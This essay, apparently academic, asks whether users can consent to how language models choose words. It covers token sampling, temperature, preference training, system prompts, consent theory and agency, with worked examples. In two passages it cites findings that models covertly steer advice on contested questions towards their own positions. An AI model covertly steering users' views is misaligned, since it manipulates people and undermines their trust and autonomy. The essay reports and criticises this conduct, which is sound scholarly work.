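# Whether users can consent to how language models choose words and change meaning

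## The argument, and how a language model chooses words

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, as do the drafting and rewriting tools in many email programs and word processors. More than a billion people use them every week, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), and a significant share of that use is for help with writing, such as revising an email or drafting a professional document.

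Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after being told what matters to the decision and understanding it. The idea developed in medicine and medical research, where it limits what doctors may do to patients. Some critics now apply it to language, arguing that people who let a model word their texts are accepting something that nobody is in a position to consent to.

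### The argument in premises

The argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A language model chooses words by an opaque process: people can see its outputs but cannot follow the reasons for them.
2. Word choice affects meaning.
3. The user cannot inspect the process, and engineers cannot fully explain it.
4. Informed consent to something requires understanding it.
5. Users therefore cannot give informed consent to the way a model chooses their words.
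6. Control over language therefore passes from people.

The first three premises are factual, so evidence about models, texts and readers can support or undermine them. The fourth is a moral premise about what makes permission valid. The first conclusion follows only if the "something" in premise 4 includes the mechanism behind the text as well as the text itself. The second conclusion needs a further premise that people lose control of any wording they have not validly consented to. That premise is doubtful, because a writer who reads and rejects every suggestion keeps control without consenting to anything. The converse is also doubtful, because an engineer who understands the system as well as anyone can and lets it write all her letters may have validly consented and still have given up control.

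Parts of the argument already appear in the literature. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) warned that opinions built into a model may be opaque to users, policymakers and even developers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes language models as opaque both in practice and in principle, and adds that this may weaken meaningful human control over them. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) come closest to making the step from opacity to consent explicit. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, they argue that if developers often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, they cannot give anyone the information that consent requires. But they are concerned with people whose data go into a model, such as a voice actor who cannot foresee what a synthetic copy of her voice will say. A chatbot's user is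 in a different position because she sees each output before using it.

*The Future of Creativity*, published in Green European Journal, states the second conclusion most forcefully. It describes automated communication as an accelerant for future "(linguistic) dictatorships" and chatbot output as strictly pre-censored using a growing list of prohibited terms. Some applications do filter what a model produces, but a list of forbidden words poorly describes how most wording is chosen, and the actual mechanism is less sinister and harder to see.

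### From text to the next word

"Chooses" is shorthand for a calculation followed, in most cases, by a random draw. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the steps in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. Software first splits the text so far into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It computes a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and divides each value by the total so that they add up to one. The result is the next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far.

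Most systems then adjust this distribution before they use it. The commonest adjustment is temperature, a number *T* by which the system divides every score before applying softmax:

probability of a token = exp(its score / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(score / *T*) over all tokens

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores and favours words that were already likely, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and gives unlikely words more of a chance. The system then draws one token at random according to the adjusted probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one until it draws a marker that ends the answer.

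A system can skip the draw and always take the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. It will then produce the same answer to the same input every time, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that such text is generic and often repetitive. Sampling from the unadjusted distribution instead produces strange sentences, because each odd word is improbable but there are so many of them that one turns up often enough to cause problems. Adjusting the temperature is a compromise between the two.

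Suppose the text so far is "The new policy is a" and, for simplicity, only three words can follow. "Change" scores 2.0, "reform" 1.6 and "gamble" 0.5. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.65, which add up to 13.99. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities in the third column.

| Next word | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
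|---|---|---|---|---|
| change | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| reform | 1.6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| gamble | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The three words make different claims. "Change" means that the policy differs from what came before. "Reform" suggests that something needed fixing. "Gamble" means that the outcome is uncertain, and hints that whoever adopted the policy was taking a chance. At temperature 1, "gamble" appears in roughly one draft in eight or nine; at 0.5, in about one in thirty. A user who receives that draft sees a finished sentence and no sign that "change" was more than four times as likely. The word also affects what follows. The model scores the next words based on a text that already calls the policy a gamble, so the rest of the paragraph may well discuss risks that a paragraph about a reform would have left out.

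Very little of this is opaque. The formula fits on one line, and as the temperature approaches zero, the top word takes nearly all the probability, so the random draw stops mattering. The opacity in premise 1 comes earlier, in why the model scored "change" 2.0 and "gamble" 0.5, and removing the randomness would not explain those scores.

### What shapes the scores

The model computes scores from its weights and the text it takes in. Training sets the weights. In the longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "gamble", at 0.12, the penalty is about 2.1; if it was "change", at 0.53, the penalty is about 0.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, so the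 scores come to reflect patterns in the source text. For example, Jurafsky and Martin note that a model trained repeatedly on sentences like "The professor said that he" may learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. Schneier and Palmer (2026) note in *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* that the source text excludes ordinary talk, which is the overwhelming majority of the language people produce.

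Preference training comes after a stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, and it rewards the model for answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. In the textbook's version, the training data pair two possible continuations of the same text, and a label, usually from a human rater, marks one as accepted and the other as rejected. Suppose that raters like drafts with a constructive tone, and that training raises the score of "reform" from 1.6 to 2.1. Its probability at temperature 1 rises from 0.35 to 0.47, and it overtakes "change". Across a thousand memos, about 120 more will describe a policy as a reform. Each memo reads well, and the slant is a tendency across many texts that may be invisible in any one of them. A writer who reads her memo and accepts it has approved that text, which is different from consenting to the tendency behind it.

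Hidden instructions also affect the scores, by changing the text from which the model computes rather than its weights. Before a user's first message, the system silently inserts a system prompt, a set of directions from the company that runs the service. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long and included guidance on tone in emotional conversations. System prompts take precedence over what users ask for, as *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains, and most providers keep them confidential. Companies can also alter them very easily. On 9 July 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, deleted a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims. Three days later it added a similar line back. On 15 July it added an instruction that answers should not stem from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or of xAI. Neumann and colleagues could date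 these edits because xAI publishes the prompts. Users of most services would have no comparable record to consult if their assistant's wording changed from one day to the next.

### What a user might want to inspect

"Inspecting the process" can mean inspecting the text, the probabilities, or the reasons for the probabilities, and the argument is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Any reader can see the words in the text, so a user can decide whether "gamble" is what she means and replace it if it is not.

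The system calculates the probabilities as exact numbers, but an ordinary chat window does not display them. Software developers, who reach the models through a programming interface, have sometimes been able to request them and set the temperature themselves. That access has become inconsistent. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, says that support for these settings varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate working steps before they answer. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one participant quotes an error message saying that probabilities are not available for reasoning models, but did obtain some from GPT-5.1. Another thread, *GPT-5 models*, describes a model whose temperature can only be 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that temperature and two related settings,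 which exclude unlikely tokens from the draw, have no effect on that Anthropic model, and OpenRouter reports the same for Claude Opus 4.7.

A patient user can get around some of this by asking for the same sentence repeatedly. In twenty fresh drafts at temperature 1, "gamble" would have about a 92 per cent chance of appearing at least once, and counting how often each word appeared would give a rough idea of the distribution. Hardly anyone does this for a memo, but it shows that the probabilities can be known even though they are withheld from users.

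A reader can't tell from a probability of 0.12 for "gamble" whether it comes more from newspaper prose, the raters' taste or a line in the system prompt. In *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, Liao and Vaughan (2023) distinguish a functional understanding of what a system does from a mechanistic understanding of how it works. They also separate two obstacles that premise 3 treats as one. The first is secrecy, because companies withhold weights, training data and other details. The second is the scale and complexity of the models, for which no technique at the time gave a complete picture of the reasoning behind an output. Full disclosure would remove only the first obstacle. How far engineers have since reduced the second is an empirical question.

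### Kinds of effect and the people affected

Premise 2 is hard to deny in its basic form, but it covers several different things. A semantic effect here is a change that a model's wording makes to what a text says, how its writer comes across, or what the model's user later thinks and says.

The memo about the new policy illustrates all of them. If its author meant "change" and the model wrote "gamble", the text now makes a claim that she did not intend. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* studies this kind of effect and notes that earlier research had documented the sameness of AI text but had underexplored its consequences for intended meaning. Her colleagues may also take her for a sceptic, or for someone more confident than she is, even if every fact in the memo is correct. The result is distortion if readers systematically see a writer differently through AI-assisted text than through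 her own. The author herself may also start to think of the policy as a gamble, or use the word in conversation. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) finds that models covertly steer advice on contested questions towards positions of their own, while users typically expect more objectivity from a model than from a person. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) notes that writing support is not neutral even when it is framed as "help".

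These effects fall on writers, readers and bystanders. The writer uses the model and sends the text. The reader receives it, often without knowing that the writer used a model. A bystander is anyone affected by AI-generated wording who never agreed to use the system, such as the official whose policy is called a gamble in the memo, or a person who picks up phrases common in a model's output from colleagues. The roles overlap, since a reader who has never used a chatbot is also a bystander. Liao and Vaughan similarly count the creators and consumers of AI-assisted articles as users of the output, and the people mentioned in those articles as an impacted group.

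The division matters for consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes as a transaction in which one person permits another to do something to her, under a certain description. The writer can therefore consent to what the model does to her own prose and reputation, but that consent doesn't cover what it does to her readers or the official.

### The conditions of informed consent

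Informed consent usually requires competence, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness, and research ethics and data protection law add the power to withdraw. A reference article also titled *Informed Consent* gives a common definition, under which a person gives informed consent if and only if she receives a thorough disclosure, comprehends it, acts voluntarily, is competent to act, and consents. Under that definition, a person has not given informed consent if any one condition is unmet, so the argument can rest almost entirely on understanding.

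Competence is the capacity to make the decision, and most adults who ask for help with a memo have it. Disclosure is the duty of whoever seeks permission. For a language model, that would be the company that offers it, which knows the system prompt and can measure at least some of the model's tendencies even where it cannot explain them. Understanding is the user's grasp of what the company discloses, and philosophers disagree about how much of it consent needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can be "fully informed" if that means knowing every fact. Voluntariness requires freedom from coercion and controlling pressure. An employee may be competent and well informed but still have little real choice if their firm has built an assistant into its email system and they have to answer at the pace the assistant makes possible.

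In medicine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the requirement of informed consent applies to substantial interventions, not trivial ones. Few people would demand it for a spelling checker. The case for requiring consent therefore grows with the size of the semantic effects, which only measurement can establish. This makes premise 4 depend on premise 2 more than the numbered list suggests.

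The right to withdraw consent is well established in other areas. Research participants may leave a study at any point, and Pistilli and Trevelin note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time. A writer can stop using a language model just as easily, but she cannot recall the memos she has already sent, and she may not notice which of her phrases came from the model. Her readers never opted in, so they have no consent to withdraw.

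## Whether consent requires understanding how the text is made

Premise 4 cannot require a person to understand everything, so the dispute is about which facts she can lack and still give valid consent. Critics of AI tend to think she needs to know how the model works. Medical ethics gives reason to doubt this, because doctors have long prescribed treatments they could not explain.

### The consent gap

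Pistilli and Trevelin give the most developed case that generative AI defeats consent. They describe a "consent gap" made up of three problems.

The scope problem is that a person who agrees to one use of her data cannot foresee what a model will produce or a company will infer from the data. For example, the American retailer Target used software to identify pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products. A father complained about the baby advertisements his teenage daughter was receiving, and later learned that she was pregnant. The temporality problem is that people cannot effectively withdraw consent. Once a person's data have influenced a model's weights, removing that influence may require retraining the model, and techniques for "unlearning" particular data are still hard to apply at scale. The autonomy trap is that consent given today may reduce a person's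 choices later, as when people share their financial histories and a lender uses a model trained on those histories to decide who gets credit.

Hugging Face's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), a plain-language version of the same work, extends the doubt to average users. Its examples, however, are still people whose faces, voices or shopping records go into a system. The three problems do not all apply equally to someone who asks a model to draft a memo.

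The scope problem is much weaker for her because she sees each draft, but she cannot foresee the next thousand drafts or any pattern across them. The temporality problem takes a different form, because the company may retrain the model or rewrite the system prompt while she is using the tool. The permission she gave in January may then apply to a tool that words things differently by July. The autonomy trap applies to her almost unchanged. If the model's wording affects what she thinks, it may also affect her later decisions, including whether to keep using the model.

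### Why telling people more may not help

Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) explains why the obvious remedy, giving users more information, has failed for privacy, the only kind of consent his argument is meant to cover. Hardly anyone reads privacy notices, and those who do often misunderstand them. In one survey he cites, 52 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential. Omri Ben-Shahar and his team showed people notices of varying simplicity and found essentially no difference in comprehension. Even Solove, after more than 25 years of studying privacy, says he does not know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. He would have to question the engineers, review the algorithms and their training data, and read the company's contracts, and then do the same for thousands of other organisations.

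Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Solove quotes, call part of this difficulty the transparency paradox. A notice short enough to read leaves out the details that matter, but one that includes them would overwhelm even sophisticated users, partly because the practices it describes keep changing. Pistilli and Trevelin use the same phrase for a different problem, that the technical sophistication behind AI's abilities also makes full explanation practically impossible. Barocas and Nissenbaum's problem would remain even if engineers could explain every output.

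A notice for a writing tool could easily be too vague or too detailed. "This tool may affect your tone" would not help anyone, and nobody could read a full account of the model's weights. A notice could instead report a measured effect, such as "in business writing, this tool chooses the more favourable of two suitable words about 60 per cent of the time". A user can understand that without knowing anything about neural networks. The paradox is therefore a bigger obstacle to explaining mechanisms than to reporting measured effects. It still applies to measured effects, because a model may have hundreds of tendencies and somebody has to decide which ones belong in the notice.

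Solove wants to keep consent, because a government that overrode every flawed decision would leave people very little freedom to decide for themselves. He proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", which would give a company only a weak and restricted licence. The company would have to obtain consent in a way that suits the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks. If this approach were extended to writing tools, an uninformed user's consent would still permit something, but less than the provider might suppose. A user who asks for help with her grammar reasonably expects the tool to preserve her claims, so her consent would not cover softening them.

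### When the decision itself is steered

In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a paper on social robots, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that users' agreement is not consent, however well informed they are, if the decision "was not truly theirs to begin with". Social robots use faces, voices or gestures to prompt the responses people normally have to one another.

Berzuk and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot urged participants to continue with menial tasks whenever they tried to stop. Almost half obeyed, even though they had been told that they could quit at any time. In another experiment, a robot kept people helping it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script matched to their cultural background. Berzuk and colleagues also discuss hidden influence, which people have little reason to resist because they experience it as their own motivation.

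The robot experiments are weak evidence about writing tools. The same authors argue that a robot in the room provokes stronger reactions than a character on a screen, and a drafting tool usually doesn't even have a face. They also accept that most forms of influence may be entirely benign, and ask designers above all to avoid compromising people's decisions about whether to use a system. Some limit on which influences count is unavoidable, because if every unnoticed influence invalidated consent, a friend's enthusiasm or a pleasant waiting room would too.

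The objection is strongest where the model influences the decision to keep using it. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to draft a memo on whether the firm should renew its contract for that assistant. If the model tends to describe AI tools favourably, its wording may help persuade the firm to consent to another year of use. A memo about parking spaces raises no such problem, even if the model steers its wording just as much. Researchers need experiments to measure how strongly suggested wording changes people's opinions, and philosophers cannot assume the answer.

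### Drugs that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and still aren't certain why it works. If premise 4 required understanding the mechanism, none of these patients could have given informed consent, a conclusion very few people would accept. A patient seems to know enough to consent to lithium if she knows its likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives.

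The history of medicine also suggests that explanations can be a poor guide to effects. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A woman who consented to the operation after hearing the theory had been given a false explanation of how it worked, and she didn't know the fact that mattered most to her, that less drastic surgery would have served her as well. Drug developers also usually begin with a theory about how a compound should work, yet about nine in ten of the drugs that enter development are never approved.

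The same reasoning appears in the debate over medical software. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against unexplainable systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. For writing tools, this distinction would separate a program that sends letters unread from one whose drafts a person checks.

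The comparison with drugs refutes the strong version of premise 4, but it does much less to show that people who use writing tools today have given informed consent. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions after trials have measured its benefits and side effects, so a patient can rely on those measurements even without an explanation of how the drug works. A user of a writing assistant often has neither the measurements nor the explanation. Her tool may also change while keeping the same name, whereas a lithium tablet has the same contents every month.

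Understanding how a model produces text can still matter indirectly. A company might measure a model's tendencies in business memos and learn little about its tendencies in condolence letters, but a good explanation of why the model favours certain words might help the company predict both. Such explanations are most useful where nobody has measured the effects, and people use writing tools for far more purposes than anyone is likely to test.

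### Ignorance of mechanism, effects and likelihood

A user can fail to understand a model's wording in at least three ways. She may not know how the model produces it. She may not know that it has a certain effect, such as making her seem more enthusiastic than she is. Or she may know that this can happen but not how often, whether in one memo in five or one in five hundred. Premise 4 treats all three as a lack of understanding, but theories of consent treat them differently.

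Faden and Beauchamp, in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A person gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises somebody to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. They reject the familiar list of conditions, beginning with disclosure, as a definition because they think it reflects medical convention and malpractice law. A physician can give informed consent to an operation she already knows about without being told anything.

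They also distinguish this kind of consent from the kind that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, a well-informed nineteen-year-old agrees to give her twin sister a kidney in a state where the legal age for such decisions is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Conversely, a user who clicks "I agree" may meet the formal rules without autonomously authorising anything.

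Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021), read Faden and Beauchamp as requiring a person to understand whatever she would consider relevant to her decision to consent. On that reading, only some people would need to understand how a model chooses words. An office worker may not care how a model arrived at "reform", while a poet who values the search for the right word may care a great deal.

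Millum and Bromwich do not think that a person must understand everything the other party ought to tell her in order to give valid consent. They cite a study of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29 per cent wrongly agreed that the treatment being tested had been proven best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. Almost two thirds did not recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If valid consent required understanding all of this, much medical research would be going ahead without valid consent.

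Millum and Bromwich's main argument compares two invented cases about a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first, the researcher knows only about A and B. She tells the participant about both, adds that there may be unknown risks, and he agrees. In the second, she also knows about C but tells him the same thing. The participant understands the same facts in both cases and is equally unable to protect himself against C, yet his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. Millum and Bromwich conclude that disclosure exists mainly to prevent a kind of illegitimate control, in which one party gets agreement by withholding relevant information that the other would reasonably expect to hear. In their view, the participant needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to.

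Miller and Wertheimer also object to Faden and Beauchamp's standard in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011). They argue that it can harm research participants by preventing those who lack substantial understanding from consenting, even when taking part would probably suit their preferences. They want the requirements for valid consent to depend partly on the balance of risks and benefits. On this view, consent to a proofreading tool would require less understanding than consent to a tool that drafts a witness statement.

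The table sets out what each position implies for the three kinds of ignorance.

| Position | Mechanism unknown | Effects unknown | Likelihood unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistilli and Trevelin | Undermines consent, because nobody can foresee the outputs | Undermines consent | Not treated separately |
| Faden and Beauchamp | Fatal only if it would matter to her decision | Fatal if the effect would matter to her decision | Fatal if the odds would matter to her decision |
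| Millum and Bromwich | Not fatal in itself | Fatal if the other party knew of a relevant effect and kept it back | Fatal if the other party knew relevant odds and kept them back |
| Miller and Wertheimer | Not fatal in itself | Acceptable in some cases, depending on risks and benefits | Acceptable in some cases, depending on risks and benefits |
| Solove (on privacy) | Weakens consent, because she cannot assess the risk | Weakens consent | Weakens consent |

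Only Pistilli and Trevelin treat ignorance of mechanism as a general obstacle. They argue that it prevents people from foreseeing outputs. Measuring the outputs or letting the user read them removes that problem, and the mechanism then matters mainly to people who care about it for its own sake. The original argument is stronger if premise 4 says that a person must understand the effects that would bear on her decision. But then premise 3, about what users and engineers can explain, no longer leads directly to the conclusion. The critic must also show that users don't know the relevant effects, or that providers know about them and don't disclose them.

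### Approving a text and consenting to a tendency

A defender of writing tools can reply that the user already knows the relevant effect because she can see the text. This is a good reply, though a limited one. A patient must swallow a tablet to find out what it does, but a writer can read the draft and replace "gamble" with "change" before sending it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* gives a comparable case from security work, in which software flags an unarmed man as a threat for reasons its operator cannot reconstruct. She watches the video, sees that he has no weapon and takes no action, so her judgement makes up for what she does not know about the software.

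A person can read a text without authorising it. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish authorisation from assent. A person who authorises something uses her own authority to permit it and takes responsibility for it. Assent may be only submission, as when a patient goes along with a doctor's orders. An employee who accepts forty suggested replies in a morning may be closer to assenting. But a writer who reads a memo carefully and sends it under her own name has authorised it, even if she knows nothing about sampling or weights.

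What the writer has authorised depends on the description she agreed to. A patient who consents to "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. Berzuk and colleagues link this case to what the philosopher Onora O'Neill has called the opacity of consent, a term that refers to permission rather than to opaque machines. A writer who agreed to "this memo" did not thereby agree to "a tool that leans towards praise", even though that tool produced the memo.

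She probably would not notice such a lean as she approves one text after another, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that her tool often chooses between two words that she would find equally acceptable, one slightly more favourable than the other, such as "reform" and "change". A neutral tool would pick the favourable word half the time, and hers picks it 60 per cent of the time.

She can learn almost nothing from a single favourable word, because the slanted tool is only 1.2 times as likely as the neutral one to produce it. Ten choices are not much more informative, because the neutral tool will produce six or more favourable words about 38 per cent of the time, and the slanted tool will produce five or fewer about 37 per cent of the time.

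A conventional statistical test has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a neutral tool (its significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the slanted one (its power). The number of choices it needs is:

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the chosen significance and power. In 194 choices a neutral tool would produce about 97 favourable words, and the writer could conclude that hers was slanted if she counted roughly 111 or more. If she wrote one memo a week with two such choices in each, this would take her almost two years. She would also have to record the word the tool passed over each time, which her screen does not show. To detect a smaller slant, she would need 783 choices at 55 per cent and about 4,900 at 52 per cent. These numbers are probably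 too low for real texts, because the formula treats every choice as independent, while a favourable word early in a memo makes others more likely later.

So careful reading protects her against a wrong word but hardly protects her against this tendency. The security operator could correct the software because a missing weapon is visible on video, whereas nothing looks wrong with the word "reform".

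We can't tell from a writer's approval of each text whether she would approve of the overall tendency, even though the tendency consists only of choices she approved. She would have approved "change" just as readily, so her approval doesn't show that she wanted the more favourable word. She may also have good reason to care about the total effect. An auditor could accept each sentence in a year's reports and still object to learning that her software had made the reports as a whole more flattering to her clients. Some writers would be pleased to learn this, or indifferent.

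The provider can measure this tendency much more easily than the user can, by having the model make 10,000 such choices automatically and estimating the rate to within about one percentage point. The user's ignorance of the tendency therefore has little to do with how hard neural networks are to understand.

### What a user would need to be told

Encyclopedia.com's article on informed consent lists disclosure of "material information" as an element of consent. Faden and Beauchamp count information as material if the person would consider it relevant to her decision. For a writing tool, this would most obviously include how its main tendencies change a text and roughly by how much, which kinds of text they appear in, and how often they lead readers to misjudge a writer. A user would probably also want to know whether the provider can change the model or its instructions without notice, and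 whether she can turn off rewriting but keep the spelling checker.

Approximate figures would be enough for her. Millum and Bromwich suggest that an adequate grasp of medical risk might mean knowing the approximate size and probability of the most common harms and the most serious ones. This standard is useful for language, where the most common effect may be slightly bland prose and the most serious may be a changed claim in a contract or a medical record. A notice covering both could still be short, so the transparency paradox would not rule it out.

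Facts about the causes of a tendency are usually less important, except when they show whose purposes it may serve. The Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of principles for medical research, requires researchers to tell participants about funding and possible conflicts of interest. These facts don't change what a drug does to the body, but they show whose purposes the research may be serving. Similarly, a user who has no interest in a model's weights might care a great deal if it preferred "reform" because a government client had asked for the word, but might not mind if the preference came from the taste of a few hundred raters. She could not tell which was true by reading the text, because it would be identical in both cases.

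Medical practice suggests that people can validly consent to effects that nobody has identified yet, since every participant in an early drug trial accepts some risk that the researchers cannot name. Faden and Beauchamp also allow for very broad permission, such as a patient authorising her doctor to make all decisions about her treatment, provided that she understands what she is handing over. A writer could likewise give an assistant full discretion over the wording of her routine correspondence, knowing that the results may be slanted in ways that neither she nor the provider has noticed.

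This permission has limits. Solove objects that privacy notices which let a company change its terms at any time amount to a blank cheque, and an agreement to accept whatever a model may later become has the same fault. Nor can a general warning replace disclosure of what the provider already knows. If a company has measured the 60 per cent slant and tells users only that "outputs may vary in tone", it is like the researcher who mentioned unknown risks but withheld risk C.

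Millum and Bromwich stipulate that the researcher who knew only about risks A and B was not negligent in her ignorance of the others, because nobody knew about them at the time. A company that has never looked for the slant cannot automatically claim the same. It would be harder for the company to show that its ignorance was not negligent if it could have checked thousands of word choices by machine and chose not to.

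## Whether writers lose agency when a model picks the words

Better disclosure would not address the argument's second conclusion, that people lose control over language. That conclusion concerns agency, the capacity to act for one's own reasons and to answer for what one has done. Whether a writer has agency over a memo depends on whether its wording is something she did or something that happened to her.

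### Words that nobody chose

Arguments that the writer lacks agency usually start with claims about the model. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a language model cannot bear moral responsibility, because responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must be able to regard its actions as its own. In Keshet's example, a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, because its reading means something only to the people who look at it.

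Keshet argues that language models, like thermometers, do not make decisions. Sampling makes their output unpredictable, but that does not make the output anyone's decision. Keshet applies the same argument to reasoning models, because a model that generates several explanations and keeps the most frequent one has not weighed any of them as a reason.

It is doubtful that a system lacks reasons just because it works mechanically. A complete description of a person's neurons firing would not mention reasons, yet people respond to reasons. Functionalists, who think that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, would raise this objection. Keshet replies that the right organisation does not make a system's states meaningful to the system, but this mostly restates the disagreement.

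Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of language. They take the enactive view in cognitive science, which treats language as something people do together, not as a stock of sentences that data could capture. Speakers have bodies, so they can fall back on shared experiences when words fail. They also repair conversations as they go, and Birhane and McGann cite a study that found a request for clarification about every 84 seconds. Speakers also have something to lose, whereas ChatGPT risks nothing by producing a sentence. Birhane and McGann add that if models felt any pressure to speak, people would probably have seen them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. *Advising or Convincing?* has since found models steering advice on contested questions, which weakens this argument, although a slant that comes from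 training need not be a wish.

The social version of the case is about accountability. Roy (2026), in *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in The Atlantic, warns that people are learning to accept "words without ownership and meaning without accountability". Penalties and disgrace restrain a speaker because she will still be there to suffer them. Roy argues, in a passage that MIT News quotes, that a language model has no such continuing self, so the usual human stakes "have nowhere to attach". Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, imagines a judge reading a beautifully written letter of remorse that a model produced. Srivastava argues that responsibility for such a text becomes diffuse and might lie with whoever prompted the model, trained it or created its data.

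### What the user chooses

But a defendant signed that letter. Suppose he read it, thought it expressed his regret better than he could, and sent it. He may have felt a great deal of remorse, even though the model had none.

A user can still choose the words when the model does not choose. Parents who cannot agree on a name might draw one from a hat, decide that they like it, and register it. They have still named their child, even though the hat chose nothing. Keshet accepts this and leaves responsibility with the designers, deployers, users and institutions around a model. Birhane and McGann call users "mature linguistic agents" and say that a model is no more a writer's collaborator than a piece of clay is a sculptor's.

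These critics also make the second conclusion harder to state. If a model is not an agent, control cannot pass to it as it would to a new manager. Control could pass to the company that trains the model, and Birhane and McGann think that such systems impress their developers' values on anyone who uses them. Or it could lapse, as in Keshet's example of a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, where nobody else has taken over. Which of these happens, if either does, depends on what the user does with the model's words.

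A writer who works from a model's draft of a memo may be making only a fairly thin kind of choice. Unlike a sculptor's clay, the draft reaches her already formed, as finished sentences. If she reads "reform" and keeps it, she has chosen it over rewriting the sentence, but not over "change", which she never saw. Had she written the memo herself, she might not have considered "change" either, but she would have had to come up with a word. Experiments can measure how often people edit or reject what a model offers.

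### How people find their own words

The argument assumes that people who write without a model can follow how they choose their words. Psycholinguistics gives little support to this. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) summarises the standard account of speech. A speaker begins with a message that is not yet in words. If the message includes the idea of a dog, that idea activates the entry for "dog" in her mental vocabulary, and the activation spreads to related entries such as "bark", "cat" and "bone". The most active entry is selected, and later stages supply its grammar, its sounds and the movements that produce them.

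A speaker retrieves words and orders their sounds unconsciously and automatically, and her errors show that she isn't supervising the process. She says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" because she retrieved a related word, or "fig beet" for "big feet" because she put the right sounds in the wrong places. Stone and Stojnić point out that this resembles a language model, in which activity passing through a fixed network also determines which word comes out.

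People are also poor at saying what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had 81 psychology students memorise word pairs and then answer questions, such as naming a detergent. They expected students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" to be more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

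When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect. These answers were unreliable. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others too many people did, up to 2.4 times as many as the cue could have influenced. The doubling of target answers suggests why the students had so little to go on. About ten of every twenty who gave a target answer would have given it anyway, and a student who answered "Tide" could not tell from her answer whether she was one of them.

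In another of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

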